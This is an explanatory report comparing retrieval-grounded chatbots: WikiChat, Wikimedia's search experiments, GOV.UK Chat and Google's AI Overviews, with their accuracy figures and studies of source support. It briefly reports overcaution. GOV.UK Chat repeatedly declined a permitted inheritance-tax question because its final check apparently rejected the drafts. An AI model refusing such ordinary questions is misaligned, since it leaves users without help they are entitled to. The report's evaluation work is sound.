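It is harder to say how much the claim-by-claim check contributed. Atlas, in the last column, is a much smaller model trained to answer from retrieved passages, with access to the same copy of Wikipedia. It beat GPT-4 by about 30 points on obscure topics and 42 on recent ones without checking any claims, which suggests that retrieval accounts for much of WikiChat's gain. However, Atlas was a dull chatbot that mostly copied from the passages and made only 1.4 claims per reply. The test did not include GPT-4 with ordinary retrieval,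 the design closest to the Foundation's plugin and DuckDuckGo's DuckAssist, so it can't show what the check adds to ordinary retrieval.

WikiChat's 97.3% and the plugin's 85% to 89% probably measure different things. WikiChat's score is for single claims, while the Foundation's definition suggests that its staff judged whole answers. If WikiChat's errors were independent, about 91% of its replies, at 3.6 claims each, would contain no unsupported claims, which is close to the plugin's result. The projects also used different questions and judges, so their scores don't show which method works better.

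Semnani and colleagues also asked 40 people to chat about a recent topic of their choice with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without telling them which. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Users' ratings were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Some people praised GPT-4 after conversations full of plausible errors that they had not noticed. Six people complained that WikiChat had not answered some of their questions directly, and the researchers found that Wikipedia did not contain the information in those cases.

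Checking made WikiChat slow and expensive. A reply took 26.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone, and each claim cost 19.6 cents instead of 0.7.

### A small model that learned the procedure

The researchers fine-tuned a small model to replace GPT-4 in WikiChat, so that the chatbot would be faster and cheaper and organisations could run it without sending users' messages to another company. They used the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA. A simulated user discussed 750 Wikipedia articles with the GPT-4 version of WikiChat, and the researchers recorded GPT-4's inputs and outputs at each stage. None of the 750 articles was a topic in the later test.

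The researchers got 37,499 examples from the recordings. One might pair a claim and two passages with GPT-4's verdict on the claim, and another a passage with the bullet points GPT-4 made from it. They trained LLaMA on these examples to produce the same output as GPT-4 from the same input. They left GPT-4's written reasoning out of the examples and merged the last two stages into one, and neither change lowered the quality of the replies.

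With the fine-tuned LLaMA, WikiChat scored 91.1%, while the original LLaMA scored 40.9% from memory. A reply took 7.6 seconds.

The fine-tuning taught LLaMA to write search queries, pick out relevant text, split an answer into claims and judge those claims, rather than teaching it the contents of Wikipedia. In most of these tasks, the prompt already contains the text the model needs, so it can learn the task without memorising the facts. It may have picked up a few facts from the 750 articles, but these are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's millions of articles.

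The results support this. WikiChat still rejected 54% of the small model's suggestions from memory on obscure topics and 64% on recent ones. Many more would have passed if fine-tuning had put Wikipedia into the model's weights. Yet Wikipedia supported 90.9% of the claims in WikiChat's finished replies on recent topics, because the search supplied the facts.

### Newer measurements

GPT-4's 47.5% on recent topics is now of historical interest, because the model had to answer from memory, while current chatbots can search the web. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial chatbots over 14 days on questions about emerging news. They averaged 88.1% correct, and the best scored about 95%. Newer models have since replaced several of those chatbots. None was limited to Wikipedia, so the results don't show how accurate a Wikipedia-only chatbot would be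 today. They do show that WikiChat's 51-point gain came from a comparison few people would now make, with a model that couldn't search the web.

Other recent work suggests that how a system handles retrieved material still matters with newer models. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Langlais, 2026) tested models on Wikidata, a large open database of facts maintained by the same movement as Wikipedia. Many of the 100 questions required the model to find and connect several facts. In the first set-up, search results went straight into the prompt, where large ones could swamp it. In the second, the system stored the results outside the prompt and the model examined selected parts. With the same models and database, the second set-up raised the score of gpt-6-luna from 49 to 61 and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, from 60 to 74.

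Researchers now also use claim-by-claim checking to grade long texts. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares recent Wikipedia articles with articles by research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long articles. A model breaks each text into single statements. One score measures how many of the Wikipedia article's facts the agent's article covers, and another measures how many of the agent's statements the cited pages fully support. WikiChat's test did not measure coverage, so a reply could get full marks even if it left out the most important fact.

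None of these tests limits a current model to the text of Wikipedia, so they offer no modern equivalent of WikiChat's 97.3%.

### Retrieval without a generated answer

WikiChat generates text and then checks it. A builder can instead show the user a passage from the source, with no generated answer. Thottingal (2025), who works at the Wikimedia Foundation, proposes this for Wikipedia in *Question-to-Question Retrieval for Hallucination-Free Knowledge Access*.

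The proposal addresses a weakness of searching by meaning. A question and the sentence that answers it have different forms, so their vectors may not be very close. Thottingal compared the query "Obama birth place" with a paragraph about Barack Obama's life and got a cosine score of only 0.64, although the paragraph begins by saying where Obama was born. The question "Where was Obama born?" scored 0.91 against a similar query.

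The system therefore compares questions with questions. Before anyone uses it, a language model reads each paragraph of Wikipedia and writes the questions that the paragraph answers. The model also sees the titles of the article and section, so it can work out whom a word like "he" refers to. An encoder turns every question into a vector, and the index links the vector to the paragraph. When a user types a query with the vector **u**, the system finds the stored question whose vector **e** is closest:

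$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\ \cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{e}_j)$$

It then opens the article and highlights the paragraph linked to question *j\**. In Thottingal's prototype, the query "length of Nile" takes the user to the relevant paragraph of the Nile article.

This limits the source more strictly than either the plugin or WikiChat. A language model writes the stored questions, and what it learned in training may affect them, but every answer is Wikipedia's own text, shown in the article next to any exceptions and footnotes. Because no language model has to write a reply, the system is fast and cheap to run.

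Thottingal calls the answers "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that no model writes them, but they can still be wrong. Wikipedia may contain an error, or the system may choose the wrong paragraph. For example, someone who asks when Mauna Loa last erupted might get an accurate paragraph about the 1984 eruption, which wasn't the most recent. The formula also always picks the closest stored question, even if Wikipedia doesn't cover the subject. To prevent this, a builder would have to set a minimum score and show no answer below it.

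Thottingal gives examples of high similarity scores but doesn't test how often the system finds the right paragraph. A score above 0.9 doesn't prove that the system found it, because the stored questions for many wrong paragraphs may score just as high. The system also can't answer questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and Thottingal did not evaluate it in languages other than English.

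### Wikimedia's search experiments

In 2026 the Foundation began testing search by meaning with Wikipedia's readers, again without generated answers. It had already paused an experiment with AI summaries at the top of articles after an overwhelmingly negative reaction from editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. One editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation.

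The new experiment adds results from a search by meaning to the usual keyword results. All the results are excerpts from existing articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *Readers/Information Retrieval/Phase 1* rules out chat, summaries and newly written answers. The Foundation planned to start in the Android app with Greek Wikipedia in late February 2026 and add English, French and Portuguese in March. Some readers would see the old search and others the combined one. The Foundation wanted at least 80% of users to find the results relevant and satisfactory, and at least 85% to correctly identify where an excerpt came from. At Wikimania 2026, the Wikimedia movement's conference, the session *Can cats see in the dark?* included a live demonstration and early findings, but its published description gives no figures.

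Editors asked what happens when someone wants something that Wikipedia can't answer, a question that applies to every assistant with a fixed source. They wanted the search to tell readers gently that Wikipedia isn't the right place to look. Others asked for more than the experiment offered. One editor thought that chat-style search would become a necessary part of Wikipedia because people increasingly expect it.

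The Foundation has published results from a separate test that did not involve readers. Its researchers took 600 search queries, had people judge which results were relevant, and compared Wikipedia's keyword search with a search by meaning. They had compiled the results for English Wikipedia by late February (Gerlach, 2026). According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run evaluation of 2 or more search models using benchmark dataset*, search by meaning was substantially better only for full questions and for queries of eight words or more, which together make up about 5% of the queries typed into Wikipedia.

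Keyword search was better at finding the right article for short and medium-length queries, which made up about 80% of the total. The two methods were about equal at finding the right paragraph for short queries, and search by meaning was slightly better for medium ones. A reranker improved search by meaning by up to five percentage points. The team therefore suggested sending short and medium queries to keyword search, and long queries and questions to search by meaning. The encoder in this test was small, and in March the team was still testing others and repeating the work in five languages.

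These percentages are for searches typed into Wikipedia's search box, which are often just the name of an article. People tend to ask a chatbot full questions, so search by meaning would probably help a Wikipedia-based assistant with far more than 5% of its queries. The Foundation's 2023 plugin used Wikipedia's existing search, and Pham and Florez suspected that the plugin's relevance score depended more on that search than on ChatGPT. A better search might have improved its answers without any change to the model.

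## GOV.UK Chat: a government chatbot limited to official guidance

GOV.UK Chat is similar in design to the Wikimedia Foundation's plugin and WikiChat, but those were experiments, while the UK government has opened GOV.UK Chat to the public. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services using the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the chatbot and has published an accuracy figure and much of the detail of how it works. Consumer and tax organisations have also tested it, because a wrong answer about tax or benefits can cost someone money.

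### From a prototype to the GOV.UK app

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype in July 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the answers. It invited 1,000 people to try a later version, and nearly 70% of the 157 who answered a survey found the responses useful. But the answers were not accurate enough for a government site, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The system handled guidance a page at a time, and some pages were too long for the model. The system also made up a few answers, mostly when questions were ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

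Two readers of that post made the common mistake of thinking that such chatbots are trained on their sources. One asked whether GDS had trained the chatbot on the whole government website, and the other asked it to publish the trained weights. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, replied that GDS had not trained or fine-tuned a model, and the weights belonged to OpenAI.

GDS later replaced OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude and ran two public pilots. In the first, on the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. GDS quietly added the chatbot to the public app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

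The chatbot uses only part of GOV.UK, which has more than 700,000 pages. GDS counts about 80,000 of them as guidance. In October 2025 the index held an estimated 100,000 pages, a number that changes daily, split into roughly 700,000 passages. GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data and others that it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. During the first pilot, the chatbot did not use the manuals of HMRC, the UK tax authority. ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) warned that this might make it less useful to accountants and businesses with complex queries.

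### From question to answer

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by engineers at the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes the system. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which GDS is part of, gives more detail. The record describes the 2025 app pilot, when the model was Claude Sonnet 4, so some details may have changed.

A user might type "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?", one of GDS's own examples. A simple program first checks the question for personal data by matching patterns. For instance, it treats 16 digits in a row as a bank card number and text with an @ sign in the middle as an email address. If it finds personal data, it rejects the question and tells the user why.

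Claude then classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer, and chooses a type of response from a fixed list. It can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. A separate check blocks inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer.

The question about the baby then goes to retrieval, where Amazon's Titan encoder turns it into a vector and the system finds the passages closest to it in meaning. The system then reorders these passages to put current and relevant guidance first, using weights for each document type that GDS's content specialists helped to set. The useful passages here come from three departments, which publish separate guidance on tax, benefits and childcare.

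GDS splits each page at its headings and sends Claude each retrieved passage with the headings above it and a description of the page. This helps with the problem in the DuckAssist example, where a definition began "It is" without naming its subject. With the headings, Claude can identify which benefit a sentence is about, though the search still has to find the passage first.

The prompt tells Claude to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to ignore its training data. Claude can't literally ignore its training data, and in 2024 Gregory claimed only that GDS's prompt had made the earlier model rely "mainly" on the retrieved text. If the guidance answers only part of a question, Claude gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance available.

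Another call to a language model checks the draft before the user sees it. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added this step after staff trying to break the system found problems that they did not think better prompts could fix (GDS, *Output guardrails*, 2024). The model compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks. DSIT says this check covers tone, language, quality and whether the draft gives advice. WikiChat's check instead compared each claim with the source.

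Finally, the user sees the answer with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. The process took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing. GDS could make it feel faster by showing the start of an answer while Claude writes the rest, but users would see text that hadn't passed the final check. GDS says it would have to redesign some of its safeguards first.

### Why GDS chose retrieval

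*GOV.UK Chat*, a short case study by the Government Digital Service (GDS), lists among the project's lessons that retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning because the guidance changes often.

According to the transparency record, GOV.UK's publishing system sends new text to the chatbot's index whenever a department publishes or updates a page. If the government raises a tax threshold, the chatbot can add the new figure to the next user's prompt without any retraining.

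This is a strong argument for keeping answers up to date through retrieval, but GDS has not published a measurement to support the claim about accuracy. GDS did not fine-tune a model in its first experiment, and DSIT says the later system involved no training either. Researchers elsewhere have run controlled comparisons of the two methods.

Retrieval also let GDS change models. One reader suggested that a smaller model that "just knows about specific information" would use less energy than a general one. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team uses smaller models where it can. Dub told another reader that GDS had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers within an acceptable time.

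### What 90% accuracy means

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% on its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, rating an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question.

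GDS checks whether answers are complete as well as whether the retrieved guidance supports them. This makes its test stricter than the WikiChat test, which ignored omissions. However, GDS hasn't published the questions, the scoring rules, or how much of the judging was automated.

The 90% also leaves out questions that received no answer. During the web pilot, some people phrased questions in ways that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. GDS then introduced clarifying questions, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is

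$$0.88 \times 0.90 \approx 0.79$$

or about four in five. This is a rough estimate, since GDS may have measured the two rates on different questions. An unanswered question is also usually less harmful than a wrong answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

The figures for user satisfaction are weaker. GDS reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but it lists only 45 survey responses for the app pilot, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. For the web pilot, it had 576 surveys, and staff also scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. DSIT adds that the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to the site's ordinary search.

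### Better models or better retrieval?

GDS credits the 14-point rise in accuracy to both its data scientists' work and advances in the underlying models, without saying how much each contributed. The published figures can't be used to separate the two effects, because GDS replaced the model and the encoder, split pages at their headings, reordered the search results, added the step that classifies questions and rewrote the prompt. The topics also changed, from business in the early part of the first pilot to all GOV.UK guidance.

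To separate the effects of the new model and the new retrieval system, GDS would need to test each model, old and new, with each retrieval system on the same questions. Suppose that the old system scored 76%, and that replacing only the model raised this to 82%. The new retrieval would then account for the other eight points. But adding the new retrieval first might give a different split, because a weak model may overlook an exception in the guidance that a stronger one would use, and even a strong model can't use an exception that the search doesn't find.

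GDS's statements don't show that retrieval alone raised the score to 90%. In 2024, GDS expected better search to improve accuracy, and its engineers now say that changes to the prompt have "significantly improved" it. GDS gives no figures for either effect. It also says that newer models are more powerful but slower, and that it accepts slower answers for the sake of accuracy, which suggests that the choice of model also affects accuracy.

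### An answer that leaves out a condition

After the launch, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot on common tax questions and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some answers were good. For example, when LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to do a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other circumstances might still require a return.

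In another test question, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to return their "heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment. People must pay this back through the tax system if their income is over £35,000. The chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

That is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the threshold applies to total taxable income, and the chatbot compared it with the pension alone, although the question left open whether the person had other income. Another £2,500 of taxable income would bring the total to £35,500, and the person would have to repay.

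The rest of the answer suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. LITRG was concerned that people might read only the first line. The guidance supports the rule and the £35,000 figure, and £33,000 is less than £35,000. But the "No" also assumes something about the user that neither the guidance nor the question states. A program that compares each sentence with the source could easily miss this, because it would have to detect that a fact was missing.

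A better answer would have begun "Only if your total taxable income is over £35,000", or asked about other income. The chatbot can ask clarifying questions, but GDS introduced them for ambiguous wording. This question was clear enough but left out a fact that the rule required.

In another case, reported by The Times, someone with an income of £99,000 asked the chatbot in a test how a £1,000 rise would affect their tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly left out the threshold and replied that they would remain eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. People lose eligibility if they expect an adjusted net income (total income after certain deductions) of more than £100,000, as Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) explains.

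The conclusion could still be correct, since £99,000 plus £1,000 reaches the limit without exceeding it. But one more pound would end the person's eligibility, and a reader of that answer wouldn't know there was a limit. The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the chatbot's tax answers were misleading. DSIT disputed this and said it had responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

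LITRG also found an error that is harder to defend, in which the chatbot said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the rise in the house's value despite receiving no money.

None of these reports shows which step failed. The search may have missed the passage with the condition, or Claude may have received the passage and left the condition out to keep the answer short. GDS would need to improve the search to fix the first problem, and change the prompt or the model to fix the second.

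### Measuring what an answer leaves out

When the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly explained that landlords pay income tax on rent and that the first £1,000 is tax-free. It also gave two reporting limits, £2,500 and £10,000, and the deadline for new landlords to register. But it didn't mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, that mortgage interest can't simply be deducted as an expense, or that new digital reporting rules apply to those earning over £50,000.

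Researchers separate these kinds of error by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the necessary facts it includes. If we count five correct facts in the chatbot's answer and three missing ones, its precision is 5/5, or 100%, and its recall is 5/8, or about 63%. WikiChat's accuracy score was a form of precision. The transparency record lists both measures among GDS's automated tests, but GDS has not published the scores.

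Recall counts every missing fact equally, though leaving out the rule that landlords can't deduct mortgage interest may cost a landlord far more than leaving out a minor detail. Similarly, a 90% accuracy rate doesn't show whether the other 10% of answers would cost people money. LITRG thought accuracy was below 90% on its tax questions, but it tested far fewer questions than GDS and gave no percentage.

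An assistant can avoid some of these errors by refusing to answer, but users are then left without an answer. Which? asked the chatbot several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and never got one. One message said the response had not met the chatbot's content guidelines, so the final check had probably rejected a draft. The links are meant to help in such cases, and they also matter legally. According to Which?, taxpayers remain responsible for getting their tax right and are unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

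The Government Digital Service (GDS) has given little new evidence about accuracy since the launch. In May it said performance matched the recent pilot. In August, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) called the risk of inaccuracy "small" and "unavoidable" but gave no new accuracy rate. Users had told GDS that the chatbot felt more capable than they expected from a government service. That reflects well on the design, but it may also make people less likely to check an answer.

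### General models on the same guidance

GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used AI assistants on questions about government, but it has not published the comparison. The closest public evidence is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, and their partners. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* tested 11 general models on questions about GOV.UK content. The prompts included no official guidance, so the models had to rely on their training.

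The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and expected answers from them. They varied the age, education, income and location of the imagined person asking, and used posts from sites such as Reddit to make the wording more natural. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. They tested most of the models on 7,355 of these and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

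Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and judged whether the expected answer supported them. The score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$P=\frac{S}{\hat K}\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *K̂* is the number of claims in the model's answer, *S* is the number of those that the expected answer supports, and *K* is the number of facts in the expected answer. By our count, the chatbot's answer about rental income would have *K̂* = 5, *S* = 5 and *K* = 8, which gives a score of 0.77. These are results for five of the models:

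| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Abstained | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The models had clearly retained a lot of information about British government services, but their means were lower than their medians because a minority of answers scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 scored at least 0.96 on half of its questions, yet its mean was only 0.81. A user can't easily tell which kind of answer they have received. In one example from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could have led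 someone to pay for an unnecessary court case. In another, Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland.

The models almost never abstained. Majithia and colleagues consider this a risk, because people may trust a model that answers even when it lacks the information. But the researchers wrote every question from a page that answered it, so a perfect model would never have needed to abstain. The test therefore doesn't measure what these models do when GOV.UK has no answer, which is a common problem for a public chatbot.

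The score is also poor at detecting omissions. Its recall counts how many of the model's claims are supported, without checking that they cover different facts. If the chatbot had spread its five facts about rental income over eight supported claims, it would have scored a perfect 1 and still left out mortgage interest. This matters because the models gave long answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku made an average of 16.6 more claims than the expected answers contained, yet its median score was 0.92. Many of its claims must have overlapped, or the judge model accepted claims that the expected answers did not support. However, the researchers checked 100 outputs from different stages by hand and found only minor differences between human judgements of support and the judge model's.

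When the Open Data Institute added three sample questions and answers to the prompt, six models gave shorter answers. Five of them scored lower, though for three of those five the mean fell by only about 0.01. The Institute suggests that models asked to be concise do not prioritise GOV.UK information. A simpler explanation may be that shorter answers contain fewer claims, which leaves fewer chances to reach full recall.

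These scores can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, which is the share of whole answers that met GDS's standard. People also use newer models now, often with web search. A fair comparison would put the same questions to GOV.UK Chat and to the version of Claude it uses, without the guidance, and have the same judges check the answers for errors and omissions. Majithia and colleagues plan to add tests with search. They will also have to keep rewriting the expected answers as the guidance changes.

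## Google's AI Overviews and legal research tools: answers their sources do not support

GOV.UK Chat can draw only on one publisher's guidance, while Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above many Google search results, can draw on any page in Google's index of the web. Google says more than two billion people see these summaries. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell lawyers AI research tools that draw on closed databases of cases, statutes and commentary. In tests, both kinds of product gave many answers that linked to real pages or cases that did not support them.

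### How Google makes an AI Overview

In its guide for website owners, Google describes AI Overviews as a form of RAG, in which its ranking systems retrieve pages from the Search index. The model also generates related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", so the answer can draw on pages that the original search would not have found.

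AI Overviews use a customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). The model works with Google's ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. An overview appears only when Google's systems predict that it will add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. Google designed overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and says they therefore generally don't "hallucinate" in the way other language model products might. But Google tells users on its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

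Google's *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of its guide, says that Google's models identify more supporting pages while they are generating a response. Some links beside an overview may therefore lead to pages that the system found to match a sentence it had already written, rather than to passages the model had in its prompt. In *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) reported in November on a new Google document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. The document covers how Google chooses links, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what publishers can do if an overview misattributes their work.

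### The Oumi analysis

In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of AI Overviews by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi tested Google's system in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3, according to the extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*

The test covered 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built to measure factual accuracy. Each question has one short answer, but the questions are harder than the name suggests because OpenAI chose ones that at least one model had got wrong, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

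Oumi automated the whole process. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a model converted to text. The program then followed the links. Many of Google's links point to a particular stretch of a page, called a text fragment, and Oumi analysed only the overviews for which it could find every cited fragment. It used GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported each sentence.

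Between the two dates, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But among those correct answers, the share that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

$$\text{October: } 0.85\times(1-0.37)\approx 0.54\qquad\text{February: } 0.91\times(1-0.56)\approx 0.40$$

| Share of all answers | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
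|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. (The title of its post calls 50% of overviews "untrustworthy", but 39% would leave 61%.)

After the upgrade, wrong answers fell by six percentage points, but correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose by about 20 points. The change helped users who never click on the links but left those who do click worse off.

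An overview counted as correct could also contain a false statement, because GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked everything in the overview. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives an example in which Google got the baseball pitcher Dick Drago's age at death right but the date wrong.

Some of the wrong answers came from pages that contained the right one. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the overview said that nothing showed the hall had admitted him. For a question about which river runs to the west of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting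 information.

### Google's objection and Oumi's interest

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. It prefers its own researchers' version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

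Errors in SimpleQA's answers could shift the accuracy figures of 85% and 91%, but they hardly affect the finding about support, because HallOumi++ compared the overviews with the cited text, not with SimpleQA's answers. The complaint about unusual questions is stronger. Few pages may cover an obscure fact, so the links could be worse than for an everyday search, and Oumi didn't address this in its reply.

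Oumi has a commercial interest in finding a high rate of unsupported claims, because such a finding would help promote a product that detects them. Its post about the study advertises its platform and offers free credits. Oumi has not released HallOumi++, so nobody else can check the judge. Oumi did check samples by hand. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, it reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but 25 is few for a study of thousands of searches.

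Oumi gave its judge only the cited fragments, with each page's title and address. A claim would therefore count as unsupported even if a user who opened the link could have found the supporting sentence two paragraphs further down. The Times described the unsupported answers as linking to websites that did not completely support them, but Oumi's test did not check the full pages. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text on the page, or sources that Google did not show.

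### Tests on other questions

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, an AI model, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page its overview cited.

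The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7% appeared on none of the cited pages, such as a claim that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival. A cited page contradicted 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

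This looks far better than Oumi's result, in which the links supported only 67% of claims. But an overview in this test contained about 13 claims, so even with a low error rate, only 41.9% of overviews were fully supported. The other 58% are close to Oumi's 56%, although Oumi counted only correct answers. This test also used real searches, which weakens Google's objection. If the errors had been independent, only about 22% of overviews would have been fully supported, so the errors tend to cluster in some overviews.

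The estimate that 11% of claims are unsupported is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cite. If those sites supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some claims about weather forecasts were also wrongly counted, because the figures on a forecast page had often changed by the time the crawler reached it.

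The closest thing to a rerun with a later system is a study of health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set that OpenAI built with physicians. They used the public version of HallOumi to compare statements in the overviews with the pages Google cited for them. The pages supported 47.1% of the statements the researchers could check. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

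The researchers then judged 100 statements themselves. They found 67% supported, compared with HallOumi's 54%, so HallOumi was too strict. Correcting for its errors raised the estimate for the whole study to 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%. Factual statements with no citation made up a further 20.8% of everything in the overviews.

| Test | Questions | Text that could support a claim | Judge | Claims supported |
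|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions from SimpleQA | The cited fragments | HallOumi++ | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, March to April 2026 | Trending searches | All pages cited in the overview | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions, 44 words long on average | The pages attached to that statement | HallOumi | 47%, or about 57% corrected |

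The April and September tests used different methods, so this table does not show a decline between them. On health alone, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims, though from only 74 overviews. The health questions in the September test were longer and harder, but difficulty explains little of the gap, because support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. The choice of which pages to check each statement against probably matters more. A statement with the wrong link beside it fails the September test, but passes the earlier one if any other page cited in the overview supports it.

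All three tests are out of date in one respect. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 Google began using a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for the hardest AI Overview questions.

### Why a correct answer may lack support

Outsiders can see the question, the overview and the links, but not the passages in Gemini's prompt, so it is hard to tell why so many correct answers lack support.

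Gemini may have answered from memory, as models do in laboratory experiments, and Google may then have attached pages on the same subject. This would fit Oumi's results, because a stronger model that remembers more facts could give more correct answers and rely less on the pages. But the same pattern would appear if Gemini read the right passage and the overview then linked to a different page. About 30% of the sites cited in the Washington University test appeared nowhere on the first page of ordinary results, so Google selects links for overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary results.

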